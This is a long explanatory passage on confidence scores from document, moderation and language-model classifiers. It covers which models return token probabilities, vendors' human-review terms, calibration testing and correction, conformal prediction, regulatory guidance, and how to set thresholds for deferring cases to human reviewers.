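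Document services such as AWS's Textract, Microsoft's Document Intelligence and Google's Document AI attach a confidence score to each field they extract from forms and invoices. If a bank uses one of them to read payslips, the score beside "monthly income: 3,200" reflects the software's confidence that it read the figure correctly. A forged payslip can still score 99 if it is legible.

Content filters often return levels instead. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades text and images by severity, normally as 0, 2, 4 or 6. Severity describes how harmful the content is, not how confident the classification is. A model may classify one remark as a mild insult with high confidence and another as a death threat with low confidence. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes safety filter settings that let a developer block content by probability alone or by probability and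 severity together. The response then reports the probability as a level, without a number. Levels are easy to read, but they limit the deployer's choice of threshold. If blocking at level 4 removes too many harmless posts and blocking at level 6 misses too many harmful ones, the deployer has no threshold in between.

Rekognition's responses also identify the model version, which is useful because AWS updates its object-detection models frequently and the same threshold may give different results after an update. AWS (2026) also closed several features to new customers on 30 April, including batch image moderation in Rekognition and a classifier for unsafe prompts in its text service, Comprehend. Existing customers kept their access, but a company that had only tested those features would have had to start again with another service.

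### From token probabilities to a score

A language model can do much of this work without special training if a developer lists the categories in the prompt and asks it to pick one. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the service returns these probabilities, the developer can calculate a score for each category.

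*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which a Gemini model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The service returns log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logprobs. Raising *e* to the power of the logprob gives the original probability.

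| Label | Log probability | Probability of the token | Share among the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 0.9788 | 0.988 |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.0081 | 0.008 |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.0036 | 0.004 |

The probabilities of the three labels add up to about 0.990, and the remaining 0.010 belongs to other tokens. Dividing each of the three probabilities by their sum gives the last column, whose values add up to one and can serve as scores.

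If a label consists of several tokens, the developer has to multiply their probabilities. For example, if the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and then, having written "not", gives "eligible" 0.95, the probability of "not eligible" is 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. If the model might write either "Refuse" or "refuse", the developer should add the probabilities of the two. Google's service lists at most 20 candidates at each step, so a label outside the top 20 has a small but unknown probability. Developers can avoid most of these complications by giving each category a short code, such as A, B or C.

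Dong suggests either applying an ordinary threshold, such as 90%, or sending a case to a person if the two highest log probabilities are close together. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between probabilities, so the difference of 4.80 in the restaurant example means that the model rated "Neutral" about 120 times as likely as "Positive". A margin of 0.69 would send a person every case in which the best label was less than twice as likely as the runner-up.

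Dong also writes that the model's reasoning is "no longer a black box", which goes too far. 0.979 is the probability that the model writes "Neutral" next, given this particular prompt. It comes with no explanation, and a differently worded prompt could change it. Many people would read the sentence about the restaurant as mildly negative, and the high probability doesn't prove them wrong.

### A percentage in the text

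If a service returns no token probabilities, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence, and it will write something like "Refuse, 85% confident". The model produces the "85" in the same way as the word "refuse", by choosing likely tokens, so the figure may not match the underlying probabilities. For example, the model might give "refuse" a probability of 0.99 but pick "85" over "90" by a narrow margin, so the same application could get 90 on the next run. Models also tend to favour round numbers, so hundreds of applicants may share the same two or three scores, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold. Developers can find out whether stated percentages or token probabilities better predict errors only by testing both against known outcomes.

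Another workaround is to ask the same question repeatedly. If 17 of 20 runs end in "refuse", the developer can use 0.85 as an estimate of how often the model gives that answer. This costs about 20 times as much as a single run, and the developer has little control over how much the runs vary. A setting called temperature used to provide that control, but Google now tells developers to remove it from requests to Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. According to LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models from many vendors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept the setting while reasoning is on.

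### Which current models return token probabilities

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025, and they initially worked on previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 too. A developer who was using Gemini as a classifier reports in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had previously worked began to fail, with an error message that the model did not support the feature. J_Kvt later asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug. An unidentified respondent answered that the change was intentional and that 3.X models no longer return the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

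Google's reference page for the interface still lists the setting without restricting it to particular models, so a developer who trusted the page could design a review process around a number that the model never returns. Gemini 4 probably does not return token probabilities either, though this is less certain and would take one test request to check. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe the features of Gemini 4 Neon at length when announcing its release in November, but do not include token probabilities among them. A user also reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer programming interface has no setting for them.

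OpenAI has also restricted access to token probabilities. GPT-4o returned them, but users report in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that GPT-5 does not, and that no OpenAI reasoning model has done so since the first one, o1-preview. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, because developers could get them by switching reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user says those requests later began to fail too, and another reports an error when asking the GPT-5.4 series for alternative tokens. OpenAI warns in its official reference, *Create chat completion*, that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. LiteLLM reports that GPT-6 Astra's interface behaves like that of the GPT-5 reasoning models, which suggests that it does not return token probabilities either.

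Much of this evidence comes from users, and some of the errors they reported may have been temporary faults. But the reports agree, and they concern the kind of request a deployer would make.

Anthropic's Claude API did not provide token probabilities in 2025, and there is no sign that the company has added them since. A developer who wants a confidence score has to ask Claude to state one, or run the same case repeatedly and compare the answers.

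Vendors have a commercial reason to withhold the probabilities, which reveal more about a model than its text does and can help competitors copy it. They also have a technical reason, which is that the probabilities can badly mislead a deployer who treats them as confidence scores. A reasoning model works through a case before it answers, and by the time it writes "refuse", its reasoning has usually determined the answer. The probability of that last word may then be close to one even if the model switched between answers several times while reasoning.

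| Service | What a deployer gets | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Score from 0 to 100 for each label | How likely the label is to be correct, according to AWS |
| Textract, Document Intelligence, Document AI | Score for each extracted field | How sure the software is of its reading |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity level | How harmful the content is |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text, with token probabilities on request | How likely the model was to write each token |
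| Gemini 3 models | Text only | The model's answer |
| Gemini 4 models | Text, probably without token probabilities | The model's answer |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 and later reasoning models | Text, apparently without token probabilities | The model's answer |
| Claude models | Text only, as far as is known | The model's answer |
| Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API | Probabilities over a fixed list of answers | How the model divides probability among those answers |

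Deployers who classify cases with a general-purpose model from one of these three companies now get less information from the interface than they once could. An ordinary image classifier returns a score by default, and for a year or two developers could get something comparable from many language models. The newest language models mostly return only a classification in words.

Language models are more open in another respect, because their criteria are more readable than anything a conventional credit model offers. The deployer writes them in plain language, can show them to an auditor, and can prompt the model for reasons. But those reasons are generated text and may not match what produced the answer.

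The decision models that vendors have launched since September restore part of the lost access to probabilities. OpenAI now sells probabilities through its Decisions API, even though its main reasoning models apparently do not provide them. But Willison's objection to Jev applies here, since a bare number comes without any reason. Deployers can also run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers and read every token probability. They then have to host it, which a small employer is unlikely to do just to get a score.

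### What vendors publish about accuracy

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2018 as a short document that reports a model's results by group and by condition. AWS now publishes similar documents called AI service cards, and Microsoft publishes transparency notes. Developers of large language models issue system cards, which can be hundreds of pages long.

The best of these contain useful figures. AWS's card for face matching, for example, reports results across demographic groups. Other documents describe limits without measuring them. In its FAQs for Rekognition, AWS says that heavy blur, fast movement and the angle of a face can reduce the quality of video analysis, and that it has not tested the service on black-and-white or infrared footage. It also recommends that the smallest face or object take up at least 5% of an image's shorter side, or 45 pixels in a 1600 by 900 image.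 A shop that runs infrared cameras at night can learn from this that it should expect problems, but not how many customers the system would misidentify.

Even a detailed figure may not hold for the deployer's own cases, because the vendor chooses the threshold at which it counts errors and the test data, which may be cleaner than what arrives from a busy office. Figures for small groups are also imprecise. If the system gets three of 100 people in a group wrong, the measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. A deployer should therefore ask how many people were in each group and how the vendor assigned them to it.

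System cards for language models contain even less that a deployer can use. They concentrate on the model's general abilities and on dangerous behaviour. Some include results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not give it enough information. A good result is reassuring, but BBQ does not measure how often the model underrates qualified applicants over 50. No vendor could publish such figures for every possible use of a general-purpose model. If an employer turns such a model into a CV-screening system and thereby becomes a provider under the AI Act, the employer will have to produce the figures that Articles 13 and 15 require.

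### What the terms require

A vendor's terms can forbid a use that the law allows. At the end of 2025, all five companies in the table set conditions on decisions that seriously affect people. Vendors revise these policies often, so a deployer should read the current version before relying on this wording.

| Vendor | Operative words | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customers must "implement appropriate human oversight, testing, and other use case-specific safeguards" | Consequential decisions, such as those on hiring, lending, housing and public benefits |
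| Microsoft | No decisions "without appropriate human oversight" | Uses with a consequential impact on matters such as someone's legal position, finances or job opportunities |
| Google | No automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" | High-risk domains, such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing |
| OpenAI | No "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" | Areas including employment, education, credit, insurance and housing |
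| Anthropic | A qualified professional "must review the content or decision prior to dissemination or finalization" | High-risk areas such as employment, finance and healthcare, where the output reaches consumers |

The differences in wording could matter in a dispute. A bank might argue that a manager who looks at weekly statistics supervises its loan classifier, but it could hardly claim that she has reviewed each refusal. Anthropic's wording is the most specific, since it specifies who must review a decision and requires the review before the decision becomes final. Its policy also requires the deployer to tell recipients that AI helped to produce the output. But the limit to consumer-facing output leaves room for argument. If a recruiter reads a model's ranking and the applicants see only a rejection letter, it is not obvious that the model's output has reached a consumer.

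AWS has a stricter rule for Rekognition when a customer uses it to help identify a person and acting on the result could affect that person's civil liberties. The decision must then come from "an appropriately trained person based on their independent examination" of the evidence. Only checking that the similarity score is high does not meet this requirement.

These terms change the result for the Manchester office in the previous section, which could lawfully reject 570 applicants unread if it provided the UK's safeguards. If its tool runs on an OpenAI model, the office is probably in breach of OpenAI's policy, because employment is one of the sensitive areas and nobody reviewed the rejections. An appeal afterwards may satisfy the UK rules, but it could hardly count as human review of the 569 decisions that nobody appealed. OpenAI could cut off the office's access if it found out. The office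 may not know which model its tool uses, so it should ask the tool's provider and check that company's terms too.

Google and OpenAI require a human check, but their newest general-purpose models apparently give the reviewer no confidence score. A recruiter reviewing 600 verdicts, all written in the same assured tone, cannot tell from the output which 30 were close calls.

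## Testing whether the confidence score can be trusted

A bank whose classifier returns a score of 0.9 still has to find out how often answers with that score are right. It can do this without seeing inside the model, by running the classifier on cases whose correct answers are known, grouping the results by score, and comparing each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. If the two differ, the bank corrects the scores and repeats the comparison on cases it has not used before.

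### Collecting cases with known answers

The test cases should come from the people the deployer makes decisions about. A provider may have tested its classifier on salaried customers of large banks, and the same scores may mean something else at a lender that serves students and the self-employed. The test should also use the same model version and settings as the live system and, for a language model, the same prompt, because changing any of these can change the scores.

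Finding out the correct answers is usually the hard part. A borrower may default only after several years, and the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. A test on past borrowers therefore measures calibration only for the kind of applicant the bank already accepts. To test the others, the bank can lend to a small random sample of applicants the classifier would refuse and see how many repay. This costs money, but few other methods give such direct evidence.

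The correct answer for a CV-ranking tool is a matter of judgement. An employer can ask two experienced recruiters to grade each file separately, without seeing the tool's answer, because automation bias could pull their grades towards it. If the recruiters disagree on 15 of every 100 files, some of the tool's apparent errors may reflect problems with these grades. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) recommends repeated labelling to reduce such noise.

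Before looking at any results, the deployer should randomly split the cases into two sets, one to work out a correction and one to check it, because a correction almost always looks good on the cases used to produce it.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of such a test is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group of cases, the deployer takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignoring its sign, and multiplies it by the group's share of all cases. The ECE is the total:

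ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 cases and sorts them into two groups. A real test would more often use about ten.

| Group | Cases | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 600 | 0.95 | 528 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042 |
| Lower scores | 400 | 0.70 | 272 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 |

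The ECE is 0.042 + 0.008, or 0.05, so on average the scores are five percentage points away from the observed accuracy. The first row should worry the bank more than the total, because an average score of 0.95 implies about 30 mistakes in 600 cases and the classifier made 72. These 600 cases are also the ones the bank is most likely to let software decide.

Some of each gap could be due to chance. With 528 right answers out of 600, the true accuracy probably lies between 85% and 91%, so the higher scores are almost certainly too high. With 272 out of 400, it probably lies between 63% and 73%, a range that includes 70%, so the lower scores may be fine. If the first group had contained only 40 cases, 35 of them right, the range would have run from about 73% to 96%, and the bank could not have told whether 0.95 was too high. Small samples also tend to inflate the ECE, because even a perfectly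 calibrated classifier will show some gap in each group by chance, and the formula ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

Errors can still cancel within a group. If a group contains equal numbers of cases scored 0.8 and 0.9, and the classifier is right on 70% of the first and all of the second, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85. The gap between them is therefore zero, even though neither score matches the accuracy for its cases.

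A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a classifier useful. If 80% of applicants repay, a program that gives everyone "will repay, 0.8" is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two applicants apart. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. A higher score is worse, and the score rises both when a model is poorly calibrated and when it fails to separate applicants who repay from those who don't.

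The bank should repeat the comparison separately for predicted defaults and predicted repayments, and for each group it is concerned about. Scores that are slightly too low for most applicants and much too high for recent immigrants could look accurate overall.

### What recent tests have found

Some of the newest calibration figures are for decision models. Allahyar and colleagues report results from the Decision Index, a leaderboard on the AI platform Hugging Face, for their own model and several rivals in October 2026. The leaderboard's maintainers scored the models, and the main ranking used questions that the developers had not seen.

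| Model | ECE | Brier score (lower is better) | Answers that were wrong despite a score of 0.95 or more | Average confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiDE V1.2 | 2.0% | 0.257 | 0.72% | +1.1 |
| StartLux v1.1 | 2.6% | 0.239 | 1.28% | +2.5 |
| mammoth-1 | 4.1% | 0.238 | 1.37% | +3.9 |
| FlexDM | 4.4% | 0.355 | 0.25% | +3.5 |
| Jeffan-31B | 4.7% | 0.249 | 1.64% | +4.7 |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.0% | 0.357 | 2.65% | +7.3 |

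All six were overconfident. In every 1,000 answers, Jev gave about 26 wrong ones with a confidence score of at least 0.95, and GLiDE gave about seven. Jev was also overconfident in Islam's test on banking messages.

The columns also rank the models differently. GLiDE has the lowest ECE, but three models have better Brier scores because they were right slightly more often. FlexDM had the fewest wrong answers at very high scores but one of the worst Brier scores. A vendor can report only the column that favors its model, so a deployer should ask for all of them.

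GLiDE's ECE also varied with the task, from 1.8% on language tasks to 3.5% on retrieving information, 3.9% on choosing software tools, 4.2% on the arts and 7.5% on knowledge questions. Since its ECE was about four times higher on knowledge questions than on language tasks, a good average is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on loan files. Larger models weren't always better calibrated either. The GLiDE model with 9 billion parameters had an ECE of 1.7%, slightly better than the 27-billion version's 2.1%, while the 2-billion version's was 6.6%.

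Allahyar and colleagues chose which rivals to show but took the measurements from the leaderboard. They also list overall scores for the decision models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but give no calibration figures for them. A bank that wants to know how well calibrated OpenAI's Decisions API is will probably have to measure it.

General-purpose language models have a history of overconfidence. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report found that the model's final training as an assistant made its probabilities less reliable, raising its ECE on a set of exam questions from 0.7% to 7.4%. In early 2025, Humanity's Last Exam tested leading models on very hard academic questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The models got most questions wrong and usually gave high confidence, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. That figure overstates the problem for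 ordinary work, since the exam includes only questions that earlier models failed. Models have also improved greatly since then.

An employer cannot infer from either result how far to trust a 2026 model that writes "85% confident" under a CV, but can test that figure like any other score. Where a service returns no probabilities, the employer can group cases by the percentage the model wrote, or by how often repeated runs agreed, and compare that percentage or agreement rate with the group's accuracy.

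### Correcting the scores

If the scores are consistently too high or too low, the deployer can often correct them without changing the model. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. It became popular after Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident and that this method removed much of the error in their confidence scores.

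The loan applicant's raw numbers were 1.5 for "will default" and 1.0 for "will repay", which gave probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Dividing these numbers by a temperature of 2 gives 0.75 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.56 and 0.44. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities closer together and one below 1 moves them apart, but the most likely answer stays the same. To choose the temperature, the deployer tries a range of values on the first set of labelled cases and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall.

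In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a single temperature cannot exactly correct the scores of both groups. Suppose the classifier has two categories and every case in a group has the group's average score. A temperature of about 1.48 lowers the first group's score from 0.95 to 0.88, which matches its accuracy. It also lowers the second group's score from 0.70 to 0.64, which makes the classifier underconfident there, since 68% of those answers were right. The ECE still falls from 0.05 to about 0.016, which is a clear improvement if it also appears in the second set of cases.

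Many services return probabilities but not the raw numbers behind them. The deployer can then raise each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescale the results to add up to one, which gives the same answer as applying the temperature to the raw numbers. Other methods fit better when a service gives each label its own score. Platt scaling uses two constants to fit an S-shaped curve from scores to observed accuracy. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It can correct more irregular errors but needs more data, at least 200 cases according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026).

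Providers can also build calibration into a model's training. Allahyar and colleagues trained GLiDE both to pick the correct answer and to match the probabilities that several other models gave to every possible answer, so it could learn how much confidence to assign to each. They did not correct its confidence scores after training.

Correcting confidence scores does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two categories, temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by confidence. With more categories, some cases can change places, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this rarely makes much difference. A bank that automates the 60% of cases with the highest scores will therefore automate almost the same cases, with almost the same errors, before and after the correction, but afterwards it will have a more accurate estimate of how many errors to expect.

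Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with one that ranks perfectly, scoring every right answer above every wrong one. If such a classifier were right 80% of the time, a deployer could accept the highest-scoring 80% of its answers without error. GLiDE was right 81.5% of the time. When Allahyar and colleagues accepted only answers scored 0.7 or higher, they kept 76.1% of all answers, and 8% of those they kept were wrong. A perfect ranking would have left no errors in that group, so even a model with an ECE of 2.0% can rank its answers far less than perfectly. To improve the ranking, a deployer needs better information about each case or a better measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several different models.

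### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the score unchanged and returns a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one at least, say, 95% of the time. The method works with any classifier that scores each answer, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose the bank accepts a 5% error rate and has 999 past cases with known outcomes that the model was not trained on.

1. For each case, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave the correct answer 0.9, the result is 0.1. A high result means that the truth would have surprised the model.
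2. It sorts the 999 results from smallest to largest.
3. It multiplies 999 + 1 by 0.95, rounding up if necessary, which gives 950. The 950th smallest result is the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new applicant, it keeps every answer whose own result is no higher than 0.70, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.30.

An applicant with probabilities of 0.80 for default and 0.20 for repayment gets the single answer "will default". The applicant from the earlier example, with 0.62 and 0.38, gets both answers. The model cannot choose between them at this error rate, so a person should review her case. With a stricter cutoff, some applicants would get no answer. Singh and colleagues treat this empty set as a sign of an unusual case and send it to a person too.

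The guarantee follows from how the results are ordered. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 999 earlier ones, her result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when the bank sorts them all together. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces more sets with two answers and so more work for people.

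The 95% is an average over all cases, so it does not limit the error rate among automated decisions. For example, if 500 of 1,000 applicants get a set with both answers, which always includes the correct one, and the other 500 get a single answer, which is wrong for 50 of them, the sets contain the correct answer in 950 cases, or 95%. But if the bank automates the 500 cases with single answers, it gets 10% of them wrong. The bank should measure that error rate directly. The 95% is also an average over all the samples of 999 cases that the bank might have drawn. For any one sample, the true figure will usually be between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

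### When the guarantee fails

A method can meet a guarantee about the average while doing badly on one group, if it does well on the others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants will repay and 100 will default. If the sets contain the correct answer for 891 of those who repay and 59 of those who default, the total is 950 and the method has met its target, even though its sets missed the correct answer for 41% of defaulters.

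Singh and colleagues show how common this is. They tested seven kinds of classifier on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions, aiming for sets that contained the correct answer 90% of the time. For the rarer category, the sets did so only 30.5% of the time on average. Among Taiwanese credit card customers, 22% of whom defaulted, the figure for defaulters was 57.7%. For failures of a component in heavy trucks, which made up 1.7% of cases, the figure was below 1% for some models. Some of the data is decades old, but the weakness comes from the arithmetic and would affect new data too.

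The remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each category, using only past defaulters for "will default" and only those who repaid for "will repay". This raised the average for the rarer category to 92.2%, but it also tripled the share of cases without a single answer, from 12.5% to 38.3%, and somebody has to decide those. The original method had left fewer cases to decide partly because it was missing cases in the rarer category.

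Setting a separate cutoff for each category requires enough past cases in each one. With a 5% error target, the formula requires at least 19 past defaulters. With exactly 19, the cutoff is the largest of their results, so one unusual case can determine it. A few hundred past defaulters would be much safer.

Setting a cutoff for each category does not ensure that the method works equally well for every group of people within it. The sets could contain the correct answer for 95% of all defaulters but only 80% of defaulters over 60. A deployer can check this by measuring the rate in each age group. Setting different cutoffs by sex or ethnic group might improve the rates, but it may breach discrimination law, so the deployer needs legal advice first.

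The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If the bank collected its 999 cases in a good year and unemployment then doubles, a new applicant's result is no longer equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The guaranteed 95% may fall to 85% without any change in the scores that would alert the bank. Advertising to a new kind of customer can have the same effect, as can an update by the provider, because the cutoff was calculated from the old model's scores. After an update, the bank can run the old cases through the new model and calculate a new cutoff, but if the population has changed, it has to collect recent cases.

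Calibration corrections fail in the same way. A temperature the bank fitted last year may be wrong now, and Rabanser and Papernot treat such changes as a separate source of error that needs its own remedies. The bank should therefore repeat the whole test regularly, and whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of applicants changes. This is especially hard for loans, because the outcomes that would reveal a problem arrive months or years later.

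### What official texts ask for

Several official texts tell organisations to measure how reliable their models are, but most leave both the method and the acceptable level of error to the organisation.

*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, recommends testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, using methods "with associated measures of uncertainty". This seems to refer more to uncertainty about the test results, such as a range of 85% to 91% around a measured accuracy of 88%, than to a score for each case. The framework, now under revision, also advises organisations to test under conditions similar to actual use, to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system, and to involve assessors who did not build it. It gives no formula, sample size or maximum error.

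In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The guidance describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what later happened. A calibration test is one form of this. If the results fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret, so a bank cannot rely on the vendor's figures alone.

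But the bank sets those thresholds itself, and the agencies will not criticise it merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. Before testing, the bank should write down the largest gap it will accept, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever it finds.

The guidance covers AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not apply when a bank classifies applications with a chatbot model. It is harder to tell whether it covers decision models. GLiDE started as a language model but can no longer write text, which is a good argument for treating it as non-generative. OpenAI's Decisions API is a less clear case because it runs on a GPT-6 model.

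The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has only partly filled this gap. Its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new guidance, withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, and said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework includes testing controls and keeping records of significant actions, but creates no new requirements for banks.

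The main guidance document for medical devices is still a draft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025, marked as not for implementation. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the document is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October.

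The draft is more specific than the NIST and banking texts about what to measure. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA refers to measures such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It also refers to results for subgroups of patients, and to studies of repeatability and reproducibility to quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. Such studies check whether a device gives the same result when somebody repeats a measurement, or when the operator or equipment changes. They don't show whether its confidence scores are right, because a device could wrongly rate the same harmless shadow as "tumour, 0.95" on ten scans in a row. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper to seek views on how to evaluate generative AI in medical devices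 before sale and monitor it afterwards.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have done work that applies more directly to classifiers. Their 2022 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, covers how to measure and report classification performance. Another project, ISO/IEC TS 25223, covers uncertainty quantification in AI systems. It was still in development in 2025, so a deployer who wants to include it in a contract should first check its status in ISO's catalogue.

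## Setting the threshold for automatic decisions

To work out which cases are worth a person's time, a deployer needs to know how often its classifier is right at each confidence score, how much harm an error does, what a review costs and how often its reviewers are wrong.

### The deferral rule

Suppose a British lender's classifier labels an application, and the label has a probability *p* of being right. If the software acts on the label, the expected cost is the chance of a mistake, 1 − *p*, times the cost of an error. If a loan officer decides instead, the lender pays for the review and still bears the cost of an error whenever the officer is wrong. Deferring the case is therefore cheaper when

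(1 − p) × cost of error > cost of review + reviewer's error rate × cost of error

Dividing by the cost of an error and rearranging gives the lowest score at which the software should decide alone:

threshold = 1 − reviewer's error rate − (cost of review ÷ cost of error)

If an error costs £500, a review costs £20 and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 20/500 − 0.04, or 0.92. For an application scored 0.90, an automatic decision has an expected cost of £50. Sending it to review has an expected cost of £40, which is £20 for the officer's time and £20 for possible mistakes (4% of £500). At 0.95, the automatic decision has an expected cost of £25 and is cheaper than review. The table gives thresholds for other error costs and reviewer error rates, with a review still costing £20.

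| Reviewers' error rate | An error costs £500 | An error costs £5,000 | An error costs £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.950 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| 4% | 0.920 | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.900 |

As long as reviewers err 4% of the time, a threshold above 0.96 is not justified, however much an error costs. Above that score the software is wrong less often than the officer, so the lender would be paying £20 for a review that makes a mistake more likely. Raising the threshold to 0.99 as a precaution would make decisions worse unless the reviewers also improved.

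That ceiling holds only if officers err equally often on every file, which is unlikely. If they are wrong on only 1% of the files scored 0.97, reviewing those files still pays when an error costs £5,000. They may also be wrong on far more than 4% of the hard files, which are mostly the ones the software defers. The lender should therefore measure its reviewers' errors separately for each range of scores. The rule also depends on scores matching actual accuracy, so a lender whose scores of 0.95 are right only 88% of the time would automate cases it should defer.

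Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits Chow's 1970 work with setting out the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer when each refusal has a cost. If reviewers never made mistakes, the formula above would reduce to Chow's rule, which defers a case when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Singh and colleagues include reviewers' mistakes in the cost of deferral, as the formula above does. On their 15 datasets, deferral saved money only when reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

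The formula can also be used to work out what a ready-made threshold assumes about costs. If reviewers err 4% of the time, TypeSafe's suggested starting point of 0.9 is right when an error costs about 17 times as much as a review. That ratio may suit a misrouted support message, but it is probably too low for a wrongly refused mortgage.

So far every error has cost the same. A lender that loses £5,000 when a borrower defaults, and £500 when it turns away someone who would have repaid, needs one threshold for approving and another for refusing. With the same review cost and reviewers as before, the software should approve without review only if the probability of default is below 0.8%, and refuse without review only if it is above 68%. Almost a third of applicants at the upper threshold would have repaid. The threshold is this low because it ignores applicants' losses. If the lender also counts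 a £2,000 loss to each applicant it wrongly refuses, the upper threshold rises to about 92%.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start instead with the number of reviews a deployer can carry out and look for the pair of thresholds that makes the best use of them. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, reviewers should take the cases whose probability is closest to 0.5. In simulations of 10,000 cases each, where most cases scored near 0 or 1, adding reviews eventually brought little benefit. But the simulations used perfectly calibrated scores and reviewers who never made mistakes, so the benefit in practice is probably even smaller.

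### Coverage, selective risk and staff time

A deployer can calculate the effect of any threshold from a set of cases with known answers:

coverage = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and 7,800 of them score at least 0.92. Its coverage is 78%. If 234 of those 7,800 automatic decisions are wrong, its selective risk is 3%.

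The other 2,200 applications go to loan officers. At 15 minutes and £20 each, reviewing them takes 550 hours a month, roughly four full-time jobs, and costs £44,000. Officers who err 4% of the time will get 88 of them wrong. The whole process therefore produces 322 mistakes, an error rate of 3.2%, which is the figure that matters to applicants as a group.

If the lender has only 300 hours of staff time, it can hire more people or lower the threshold until only 1,200 cases fall below it. It could instead keep the threshold and cut each review to eight minutes, but if the officers' error rate then rose to 10%, the right threshold would fall to about 0.88, even though each review would take only about £10.70 of an officer's time. Reviewing an application scored between 0.88 and 0.92 would then cost more than leaving it to the software.

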